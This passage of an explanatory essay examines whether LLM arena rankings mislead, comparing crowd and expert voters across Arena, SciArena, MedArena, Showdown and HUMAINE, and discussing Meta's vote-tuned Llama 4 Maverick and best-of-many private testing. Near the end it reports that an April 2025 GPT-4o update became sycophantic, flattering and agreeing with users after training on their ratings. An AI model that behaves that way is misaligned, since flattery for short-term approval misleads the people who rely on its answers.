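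This stability answers part of the defenders' point, since disagreements about individual responses partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. They also partly cancel out in a lay crowd, however, and a different kind of voter might produce a different ranking that is just as stable.

Experts also differ in what they value. Among the five who compared research reports for Hwang and colleagues, one mostly preferred reports that covered the expected points and stayed relevant, while another cared more about whether citations supported every claim. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found similar differences among nine experts who scored business proposals. The researchers also tried to make a small language model imitate each expert. Adding an expert's own written criteria to the model's background information made the imitation worse for seven of the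 nine. The experts may judge partly by things they can't put into words, which would be a problem for rubrics (written marking schemes). But they wrote their criteria after scoring, and the model may have used them badly.

How well experts know a subject can also affect their judgments. Hwang and colleagues first gave experts questions near their own field, then had them write questions on subjects they knew intimately. An AI judge agreed with the experts' overall preferences 65.0% of the time in the first round and 57.3% in the second. That drop could be chance, since the rounds had 60 and 75 comparisons and used different questions. In a more revealing follow-up, the team showed experts the AI judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about which passages were relevant. Experts working near their field switched to the AI's view significantly more often than those working on subjects they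 knew intimately, who more often called the difference a matter of opinion.

Some self-described experts may have no relevant advantage. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowd workers 69.0%. Local students with training in the subject were right 80.8% of the time. Asking arena voters whether they are experts might therefore reveal very little about their expertise.

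Miroyan and colleagues argue in defense of their own voters that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it, so even an expert may not know what that person wanted. A programmer who asks for a quick script, for example, may rightly prefer ten rough lines to the elegant solution that an outside expert would choose. The argument is strong for requests like this one, but it doesn't justify the vote of the user who asked about cake pans, whose intent was clear and who still chose the wrong answer.

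### Mistakes and tastes

Experts are usually better judges of factual questions, such as whether a pan is big enough or whether a source supports a claim. Lay people can also do well on such questions when researchers ask about them directly. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowd workers' ratings of how true statements were with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, and the combined crowd ratings tended to be higher for statements the fact-checkers rated as more true. Arena voters, however, are asked which answer they prefer, not which is true. Each battle also ends after a single vote, so no second voter can correct a mistake about that pair of answers.

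An expert's single reading is a better guide than a hurried vote, but experts miss errors too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in chatbots' medical answers, reports that individual annotators were likely to miss errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. In the same study, medical experts then reviewed 124 passages from another dataset where an AI judge disagreed with the original labels, and found more missed errors.

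The quality of fiction is much more a matter of taste. Trained readers can explain their preferences better and agree on them more, but that doesn't make a general reader's enjoyment a mistake. Resemblance to a particular author is closer to a fact. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. Wallace was famous for long sentences, so their length is a poor reason to call the imitation bad, though the judge could reasonably dislike reading it.

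When someone asks for medical advice or emotional support, their high rating of a reply shows that it comforted them, but not that it was safe or will help them next month.

An arena could tell mistaken votes from matters of taste by showing some voters a fact-check after they vote and asking whether they stand by their choice. The cake-pan voter would probably switch, while a reader who likes plain prose probably wouldn't. The fact-checks would need to be reliable. The experts who changed their minds after reading an AI judge's explanation were working close to their own field, and ordinary voters might be swayed even more easily by a wrong explanation.

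## Rankings recomputed for expert users and other groups of voters

Two groups of voters can disagree about many individual answers and still rank the models in the same order. To find out whether a pooled ranking misleads experts or minorities, researchers have to recompute it from those people's votes, or from the kinds of prompts they write, and see which models change position. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyze LMArena's data in *Who Defines "Best"?* and argue that a single score often hides how models behave on different types of prompts.

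### How Arena decides what is "expert"

Arena announced its expert ranking, Arena Expert, on 5 November 2025, together with its rankings by occupation. The announcement said the aim was to test models on "expert-level problems, drawn from real work". Later descriptions put more emphasis on who the prompts came from. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, a December 2025 analysis, describes Arena Expert as the hardest prompts "from expert users", and Arena's help page attributes the prompts to "expert contributors".

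Neither description mentions any check on who these users are. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedArena*, a paper about an arena for clinicians, that Chatbot Arena doesn't require users to authenticate themselves. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a conference talk about Arena's data, Gostev (2026) recommends the launch post as an explanation of how Arena identifies expert-level prompts. On this evidence, Arena classifies prompts as expert-level without verifying who wrote them.

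An older category worked the same way. In LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), the arena's team scored each prompt on seven criteria, including domain knowledge, complexity and technical accuracy, all of which describe the prompt rather than the person who wrote it.

A prompt is still some evidence about its writer, who is also the voter. Few people without medical training ask how to manage a rare immune disorder in a patient with a negative workup. But a student who pastes in a difficult exam question could count as an expert, while a cardiologist who asks for a packing list would not. Arena's expert ranking is therefore based on votes from crowd users whose prompts suggest expertise, and a prompt is weaker evidence of expertise than a medical licence or a list of publications.

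### A near-tie that becomes a 105-point lead

The December analysis compared the general and expert scores of 139 models, all with at least 1,300 Arena points. LMArena calls the difference between a model's two scores its expert advantage. One pair of models stood out:

| | General prompts | Expert prompts | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |
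| Expected win rate for Opus | 49% | 65% | |

These models were effectively tied on their general scores, but voters preferred Opus almost two times in three on expert prompts.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a single model's expert advantage depends on how Arena lines up the two scales. Adding 20 points to every expert score, for example, would turn Grok's −25 into −5. The 110-point gap between the two models' advantages is the same however the scales are lined up.

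The two models have nearly the same general score but end up 105 points apart on expert prompts. A sharper separation between strong and weak models can't explain this gap, because it would raise the best models' scores and lower the worst models' scores without changing the order. It could still account for many of the positive and negative figures in the analysis.

The advantages that LMArena reports vary widely:

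| Model | Expert advantage |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +85 |
| Qwen3, thinking version | +64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking version | +57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking version | +52 |
| Grok 4 | +22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +9 |
| Grok 4.1 | −25 |
| GPT-4o, several versions | −29 to −39 |
| Gemma, Google's open models | −33 to −70 |

Thinking models, which work through a problem before they answer, had a median advantage of +15, compared with −9 for the others. That 24-point gap is modest. A thinking model that was level with a non-thinking model on general prompts would get about 53% of the wins on expert ones. Clear exceptions included Opus 4.5, which gained more without thinking than with it, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a thinking model with an advantage of −11.

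The most striking numbers probably overstate the difference. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 only a week before LMArena took its data on 1 December, so the model can't have collected many expert votes, and the analysis gives no margins of error for the advantages. The highest of 139 uncertain estimates is probably partly due to luck. The Grok 4.1 figure covers only one version, and the Grok 4.1 family averaged −8.

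Style control, which LMArena applied to the scores in this analysis, could instead understate the difference between expert and crowd rankings. If crowd voters reward long answers more than experts do, style control would remove most of that difference before the rankings were compared. The same comparison without style control might show larger changes and would better test the complaint about polish.

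LMArena doesn't report a rank correlation between the general and expert rankings, so its analysis shows that some models change position a lot but not how similar the two rankings are overall. It has since released the full history of its leaderboards, covering dozens of categories, so outsiders can calculate the correlation and check whether Opus kept its lead.

### Harder questions or different judges?

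Expert prompts differ from general ones in at least three ways. They are harder, they cover different subjects, and different people judge the answers. A model's advantage on expert prompts combines the effects of all three.

The difficulty of the problems could change a ranking even if the voters stayed the same. Suppose that every voter, expert or not, recognises a correct answer, and that two models each solve 90% of easy problems, but one solves 70% of hard problems and the other only 40%. The models will tie on easy problems. On hard ones, if their failures are unrelated, the first model will be the only one to succeed in 42% of battles and the second in 12%. The first will win 78% of the battles where only one succeeds, a lead of about 218 points.

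The thinking models' gains fit this explanation, since extra reasoning should help most on difficult problems. OpenAI's results fit too, as GPT-5 and the o3 and o4 models gained 14 to 35 points while the older GPT-4 family lost 13 to 39. The result for Opus 4.5 fits less well, because its thinking version should have gained more than the plain one if hard reasoning were all that mattered. Perhaps the people who write expert prompts also like something about how Opus answers, or the 33-point gap between its two versions is mostly noise.

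The newest figures, from 2026, measure how often voters reject both answers. Gostev looked only at battles between the top 25 models, so that weak models wouldn't dominate the result. The share of votes that rated both answers bad fell from 17–20% before thinking models arrived to about 9% in the latest period. On expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Voters' standards could still have risen over this time, because the models improved too.

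People with expert software questions are thus still more likely to be dissatisfied. They may be more demanding judges, or may ask for things that models can't yet do. Gostev warns that requests have become harder over time, which makes changes hard to interpret even within one category. Results improved less in medicine, finance and law than in quantitative subjects such as mathematics and physics. He suggests that developers may have put less training effort into the first three.

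Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing experts' votes with other people's on prompts of similar difficulty and subject. They would need information about the voters as well as the prompts.

### Arenas that admit specialists

Some arenas start with the person. SciArena and Ideation Arena recruited researchers, MedArena admits only clinicians, and Scale AI's Showdown records its voters' professions. The checks vary a great deal:

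| Arena | Voters | How the arena checks them | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 102 researchers at first, later the wider research community | The first group had at least two peer-reviewed papers each; later voters pass only a check for abnormal voting | 20,832 |
| MedArena | 357 clinicians | A verified account on Doximity, a network for doctors, or a US provider number; credentials from other countries are unverified | 1,571 |
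| Ideation Arena | 105 computer science researchers | They report their own fields and submit papers they have written or studied | Over 6,000 |
| Showdown | Scale's contributors in more than 100 countries | Software assigns a profession from the latest job title on their résumé | 108,176 in the study by profession |

SciArena's January 2026 ranking was very different from Scale AI's general Showdown ranking from early 2026. OpenAI's o3 came first in SciArena, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. In Showdown, o3 was joint 22nd of 26 entries and GPT-5 was 24th. Twelve models appear in both rankings in closely matching versions, and the rank correlation between their positions is about 0.18.

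This comparison is rough and depends heavily on a few models. Leaving out o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini, all from OpenAI, raises the correlation to about 0.55. The tasks on the two sites also differ. SciArena gives both models the same retrieved papers and strips out formatting, so a model that is excellent at synthesising papers might rank first there whoever was voting. The comparison shows that a general ranking can be a poor guide to a specialised task, but not how much of the difference comes from the researchers' judgement.

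SciArena's rankings for separate disciplines are more alike. Among the 38 models with at least 100 votes, the rankings on natural science questions and on humanities and social science questions have a correlation of 0.71. Three models led the four disciplines: o3 in natural science and engineering, Gemini 3 Pro in healthcare, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 was second in natural science but 18th in the humanities. But it had appeared in only 200 battles across all the disciplines, so chance could account for much of that difference.

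### What clinicians chose

MedArena checks voters' identities most strictly, at least for Americans. More than 84% of the voters who gave their credentials were physicians, and 62% of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience. They asked their own questions. About a third concerned medical facts and evidence, and another third concerned treatment and guidelines.

Wu and colleagues found that, by November 2025, voters whose licences had been checked ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking first of 12 models, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet last. Gemini 2.5 Pro had led LMArena's general ranking that May, so in this case checking licences did not put an unknown model at the top.

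The result for GPT-4o is more surprising. On Arena, it was among the models that lost most on expert prompts, but MedArena's clinicians preferred it to most of its rivals, including OpenAI's own thinking model o1. Both results can be true because the arenas compare different sets of models and Arena's expert prompts cover many subjects besides medicine. Still, it is unsafe to assume that experts in every field dislike a model with a low expert advantage. MedArena is also small, averaging about 260 battles per model.

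Bold text and lists significantly predicted clinicians' votes. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, but length was not a significant predictor in the full regression. Style control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro to first place and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to third, though the ratings before and after correlated at 0.96.

Voters gave written reasons for only 153 of the 1,571 votes. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Accuracy may have mattered just as much to clinicians but gone unmentioned when both answers were correct. One clinician who cited accuracy had correctly identified a brain abnormality typical of Alzheimer's disease and noticed that the losing model had invented a feature of the image, an error a crowd voter would probably have missed.

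Even verified experts' preferences don't fully capture quality. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* analyses 18,685 preferences from 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries, who compared 13 clinical models. Models that clinicians often preferred could still fail seriously on accuracy and harm at substantial rates. A clinician comparing two answers may choose the more useful one even if it contains an error. The serious failures also varied between medical specialties, so a good average could hide a dangerous weakness in one of them.

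### Researchers judging research ideas

In Ideation Arena, computer scientists compare AI-written research proposals. Chen and colleagues controlled the prompts as well as who voted. They gave every system the titles and abstracts of the same earlier papers and asked for a new idea, rather than letting people ask whatever they liked.

GPT-5.1 came first, Claude Opus 4.5 third and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourth. Showdown's general voters ranked both Claude models above GPT-5.1. DeepSeek V3.2 came below all three in both rankings. The order of those three therefore changed, but four models are too few for a rank correlation to mean much.

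The software around a model made a larger difference. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked seventh on its own, but it ranked second, with 177 more points, when used through AI-Researcher, an agent that organises the model's work into steps. Other agents built on DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower than the model alone. Someone looking for help with research would therefore learn little from a general ranking of models without agents.

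The judges' fields within computer science mattered much less. When Chen and colleagues removed one field at a time and recomputed the ranking, its average correlation with the full ranking was 0.998. Small trials with biologists and physicists produced broadly similar results. The rankings were stable among researchers judging proposals under the same rules, but the study had no lay voters for comparison.

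### Software engineers and everyone else

Showdown comes closest to comparing experts and non-experts in the same arena. Showdown's voters are unpaid contributors who get free access to leading models, which they use for their own work and private questions, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). The site occasionally offers them a second answer to compare, and they can decline to vote.

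Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used a language model to sort the voters' job titles into 12 professions. To test whether knowing a voter's profession helped to predict votes, they fitted one regression with profession and one without it, and measured how much better the first fitted the data.

Adding profession to the regression significantly improved its fit. This added 209 terms, which would be expected to raise the test statistic by about 209 if they were meaningless, but they raised it by 393. When the team also accounted for the topic of the prompt, the increase fell to 305, still well above what chance would produce. Judging roughly by the excess over 209, topic explains about half of the apparent effect of profession.

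A statistically significant effect can be small, especially with more than 100,000 votes. The test statistic shows that professions differ, but not how many places models move in the rankings. It could also exaggerate the evidence if some contributors voted many times, because votes from a few prolific lawyers with unusual tastes could look like a difference between lawyers and everyone else.

Gu and colleagues used 32,535 battles about coding tasks to rank the models separately for software engineers and for people in other professions. Engineers rated all four versions of the Claude 4.5 models in the comparison clearly higher than people in other professions did. The same family also did relatively well on Arena's expert prompts, although Arena had classified prompts and Scale had classified people. The agreement between two different methods with different voters makes it more likely that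 these models really do appeal to people with technical expertise.

Difficulty is still a problem, but a smaller one than on Arena. In medicine and law, more than half of professionals' questions about their own field counted as highly difficult (61.2% and 50.7%), and other people's questions were much easier. The difference was smaller for software, but people who work in technology still ask about different things from everyone else. Software engineers and data and IT specialists wrote half of the prompts about running large software systems, compared with 30% of all technology prompts. These figures don't separate engineers from the data and IT specialists, whom the coding comparison counted as non-engineers. Still, engineers may prefer Claude because it is better at the tasks they bring, not because they judge the same code differently.

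That distinction may not matter to someone choosing a tool. A software engineer wants to know which model engineers think does best on their questions, and a separate ranking shows this whatever the cause. But the distinction does matter to the criticism of crowd voters. If engineers prefer Claude only because they ask harder questions, the crowd could be judging its own easier questions well.

### Reversals between languages

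People who write in different languages can also prefer different models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* compares votes on English, Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts, using the votes that LMArena released from spring and summer 2025. For each pair of models, it estimates how often the majorities in two different language groups would favour opposite models if the groups were picked at random, with larger groups more likely to be picked.

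For the five pairs with the most disagreement, this reversal rate was 42 to 47%. Most of the disagreement was between English and the other languages. For example, voters writing in other languages liked Gemini 2.0 Flash substantially more, relative to Claude Opus 4 Thinking (the stronger model overall), than voters writing in English did.

These rates cover only the five most disputed pairs, so they don't mean that nearly half of all comparisons change direction. They also show only which model has the majority, not how large the majority is. If 51% of English voters prefer one model and 51% of Polish voters prefer the other, that counts as a complete reversal, though the groups hardly differ.

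Sampling error can also produce reversals, since two equally popular models would have opposite majorities in two languages about half the time. If 136,000 votes were spread evenly over 50 models, each pair would get about 110, and only a small part of those would be in Polish, Russian or Chinese. The most disputed pairs may therefore include some models that are about equally popular. A rank correlation between the English and Polish rankings would show more about the whole order, but the study doesn't give one.

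Real differences between language rankings may reflect how well the models write each language rather than differences in taste. Gemini may write better Polish than Opus does, for example. Either way, a Polish speaker should look at the Polish ranking. The researchers instead propose "robust lotteries", which spread the choice over several models to protect the group that would otherwise be served worst.

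### Age, ethnicity and politics

The best data on other groups of voters comes from HUMAINE, which Prolific built to address self-selection among voters. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and divided them into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose their own topic, exchanged at least three messages with two anonymous models and then picked a winner. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

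Age made the most difference to the rankings. The table shows how far, on average, a model's position in one group's ranking was from its position in the overall ranking of 28 models. The last column is an estimate that assumes the shifts follow a bell curve.

| Characteristic | Average shift in rank | Approximate rank correlation with the overall order |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places | 0.91 |
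| Politics | 1.5 places | 0.97 |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places | 0.98 |

If two rankings of 28 models were unrelated, a model's position would differ by about 9.3 places on average. By that standard, even the oldest and youngest voters broadly agree with the overall ranking, and people of different ethnicities or political views rank the models in almost the same order. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so these small shifts could be partly noise.

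An individual model's rank can still differ widely between age groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it fell to fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people, coming first in both countries. The preferences of younger users would thus mislead someone building a service for British pensioners, although the two overall orders are similar.

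Older participants were also slightly more likely to call a tie, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people notice less of what distinguishes the models for younger people. But participants chose their own topics, so the age groups, like experts and other users, may have asked about different things. The effect of age therefore includes any effect of their choice of topic.

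The researchers' statistical model estimates each group's preferences partly from everyone else's, which stops a handful of odd votes from producing a large difference. This makes the reported differences more trustworthy, but it may also have hidden some real ones.

Rankings also depended on the question people answered. When participants compared the models on four specific qualities, Magistral ranked second for how smoothly it interacted but 12th for trust, ethics and safety. That ten-place gap is as large as any of its differences between age groups. On trust, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Most people evidently couldn't tell from an ordinary conversation which model was more trustworthy, which is another reason not to treat overall preference as a measure of safety.

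HUMAINE's sample is very different from LMArena's. Only 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for technical help, whereas about a quarter of LMArena's users work in software. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE and also ranked first overall in LMArena's votes from spring and summer 2025. Self-selection doesn't seem to have given LMArena the wrong leader in this case, though it may have affected the order of the models below it.

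Differences between groups may be larger on questions of values. Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, found significant divides between demographic groups in their preferences among chatbots' answers to personal dilemmas. Tentative phrases and other features of the wording helped to predict which groups would like an answer. Personal advice made up only about a tenth of HUMAINE's conversations, so an overall ranking could easily miss such a disagreement.

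HUMAINE also didn't group people by education or profession, so the broad agreement it found between ethnic and political groups doesn't show whether doctors and their patients would rank the models in the same order.

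## What happened when models were tuned to win votes

A ranking can also mislead if a developer makes a special version of its model for the voters. Meta did this with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, and Surge AI uses the case as its main example of what is wrong with arenas.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Maverick on 5 April 2025 and let anyone download it the same day. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1417 but attributed it to "an experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that score was slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and testers soon noticed that the version in the arena wasn't the one Meta had released.

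LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its statement, reposted by Willison (2025), said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena intended and should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to revise its rules and to rank the downloadable version too.

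The published battles contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version of Llama 4 had ranked second, while the downloadable version was 32nd by 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that many models' scores differed only marginally, so the 30-place gap may be less dramatic than it sounds.

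Style control moved the experimental version from second to fifth. If length and formatting had accounted for its whole advantage, it should have fallen close to the released version. Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from something else, though the comparison is rough because the two rankings use different scoring methods. A cheerful tone probably helped, since the experimental version also lost ground when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis. Its answers may also have been better in ways that voters noticed. To find out, researchers could give both versions the same prompts and have experts compare the answers.

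In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a later interview with Meta's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about the released model, which had by then slipped to 35th. Zuckerberg replied that it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no tuning of that kind. He also said that optimising too much for such benchmarks had "led us astray" and had not produced the models that people used most or rated best in Meta AI, the company's assistant.

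Zuckerberg had a reason to play down a leaderboard on which his released model did badly, and he gave no usage figures. But if he is right, the critics' case becomes more complicated. Almost a billion people a month were using Meta AI, and most of them were surely not experts. Their preferences apparently differed from those of arena voters, so Meta may have tuned for a taste specific to those voters, or to comparing two answers, rather than one shared by lay people in general.

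When Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

### Publishing the best of many scores

The experimental Maverick was one of many unreleased models tested in the arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 from Meta and ten from Google in the main arena between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no unreleased models from academic labs.

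Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. They disclose this, and it is a reason to check their figures carefully.

Their main argument is statistical. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and which prompts they wrote. A developer that tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose $N$ variants are all equally good, with true strength $\beta$, and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be

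$$E[\text{best score}] = \beta + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ grows with the number of variants. The table assumes a margin of uncertainty of ±20 points, which makes $\sigma$ about 10. That is roughly the precision of 1,200 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents.

| Equally good variants tested | $c_N$ | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
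| 10 | 1.54 | 16 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 points |

Cohere tested this on the real arena in March 2025 by entering the same small model, Aya Vision 8B, under two names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap is well within the margin of error, but a developer could still have published the higher score. Cohere also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

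The study's simulations gave larger effects, but the reported figures don't agree. In one place, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Under the formula above, the first gain requires a spread of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27. With spreads that wide, most of the gain would come from real differences in how much voters like the variants, and those differences would remain as more people voted.

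When a developer tests several variants in the arena and publishes the best score, any part of the lead that comes from luck makes that score too high. Real differences between the variants don't distort the score, but they let the developer select for voters' taste. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that a developer usually finishes with several candidates that are good at different things, and that a clear lead in the arena can decide which one it releases. If voters like emojis, the developer can end up with a model that uses them without ever training it to.

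### What developers can learn from the arena

Developers can also learn from the prompts and votes that their models collect. The team estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Entering more variants brings in more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the model receives, whereas one whose model runs elsewhere may have to ask the arena for a 20% share.

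Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much arena data helps, the team fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena battles supplied 0%, 30% and 70% of their training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The team compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge.

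| Training examples from the arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement on ArenaHard equals about 200 points on the arena's scale, while knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains do not carry over to tasks outside the arena.

That conclusion is too broad for one multiple-choice test. Training on conversations can make a model much better at explaining things without teaching it new facts, and MMLU doesn't measure that improvement. GPT-4o may also have rewarded style, as human voters do. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the model learned to please or learned to answer this kind of question well, and these explanations have opposite implications for the critics. Having human experts judge the same ArenaHard answers could have shown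 which was right.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed the study claim by claim. Their disagreement over the share of open models is mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to the study's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models, which the study reports separately, brings the total to 38.6%.

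Arena replied that the 100-point boost came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. That estimate is plausible for the effect of luck alone, since the formula gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 decisive votes each. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This argument assumes that the variant voters prefer is the better one, which the critics deny.

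Arena responded similarly about the two copies of Aya Vision, saying that their margins of error overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because choosing the best of several scores exploits that noise.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. The study describes private testing of multiple variants as an unstated policy open to a few favoured companies. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many variants as its capacity allows. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. However, Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording was unclear. Even if the policy was open to all, it could still mainly benefit the companies that knew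 about it and could afford to build many variants.

Arena didn't deny showing highly rated models more often, and said this gives visitors a better experience. It also objected that the training experiment's 112% gain (from 23.5% to 49.9%) was on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge and no human votes, and so was not a gain in the arena. That objection is fair, although ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with the arena's, according to the study.

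In an earlier response, Arena said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this does not address cherry-picking, since a developer can see all its private scores before deciding what to release. He asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores.

The rules have since become stricter, but they don't require such a note. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This would rule out a repeat of the Maverick case. If a developer tested its model anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Developers may still test several variants and see the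 results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every score and allowing perhaps three variants at a time.

New votes gradually correct a score that was inflated by luck, and they do so faster if Arena discards the old votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, a score that was 20 points too high after 1,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 more. New votes do not remove the advantage of a variant that a developer chose because it suits the voters' taste.

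The size of the inflation on the real leaderboard is still disputed, as is whether smaller developers had the same chance to test. The scores of the withdrawn variants would largely settle the first question. It is reasonable to conclude that developers can target voters' taste in style, as Meta did, and that some published ranks were too high.

Neither the Maverick case nor private testing shows that most high-ranked models are generic. The Maverick case came to light because Meta released a different version from the one it tested, so the case doesn't reveal how many developers tune for votes and release the same model. Private testing is weak evidence about the quality of a model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came from one of the companies that did the most private testing, but it also ranked first in Prolific's demographically balanced sample, where people voted on a separate platform.

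### Liking an answer and working with a tool

In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Sean Goedecke suggests why a model can win votes and still disappoint its users. People who ask a question only to compare the answers may be swayed by length and friendliness, while people debugging code will end up using whichever model solves the problem fastest. He also thinks people struggle to judge content once models are good enough. When he asked the arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, he got two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he couldn't tell which was better.

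Usage data offer some evidence for this. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th in the arena, but Willison noted that it led the monthly ranking of OpenRouter, a service that developers use to reach models from many companies. OpenRouter ranks models by how much text they process for its customers.

OpenRouter's customers also choose partly on price, and two cheap models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, came second and third. Willison pointed out that one very large customer could shift the whole list. The customers are also mostly building software, and software engineers rated Claude highly in Scale AI's blind comparisons too. The difference between the two rankings may therefore depend more on who is choosing than on the method they use. A better test of Goedecke's argument would have the same people vote blind on single answers and then work with each model for a week.

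Something similar happened outside the arenas on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with them whatever they said. OpenAI withdrew the update and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Unlike arena voters, ChatGPT's users knew whose product they were using, and their ratings didn't feed a public ranking.

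OpenAI explained in a later post that the update had added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

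OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the launch. In such trials it looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, positive results persuaded the company to go ahead, although some of its testers had said the model seemed slightly "off". Nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy.

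A few experienced testers noticed a problem that did not show up in users' ratings. This is a single case, and the testers' warning was vague. Ordinary users also complained, so it was not simply a matter of experts knowing better than the public. People may enjoy a flattering answer and tire of it after a few days, or the users who complained may not have been the ones who gave good ratings. Either way, the case is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide for training, and an arena vote is also an immediate reaction, usually to a single exchange.

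### A model that predicts the votes

Since July 2026, Arena has been able to rank a new model before anyone has voted on it. Its AutoEval system uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes. According to Arena, the system takes real prompts and answers from live battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model then scores every answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted vote.

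Arena combines the predicted votes with human votes on other models and calculates Arena points as usual. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

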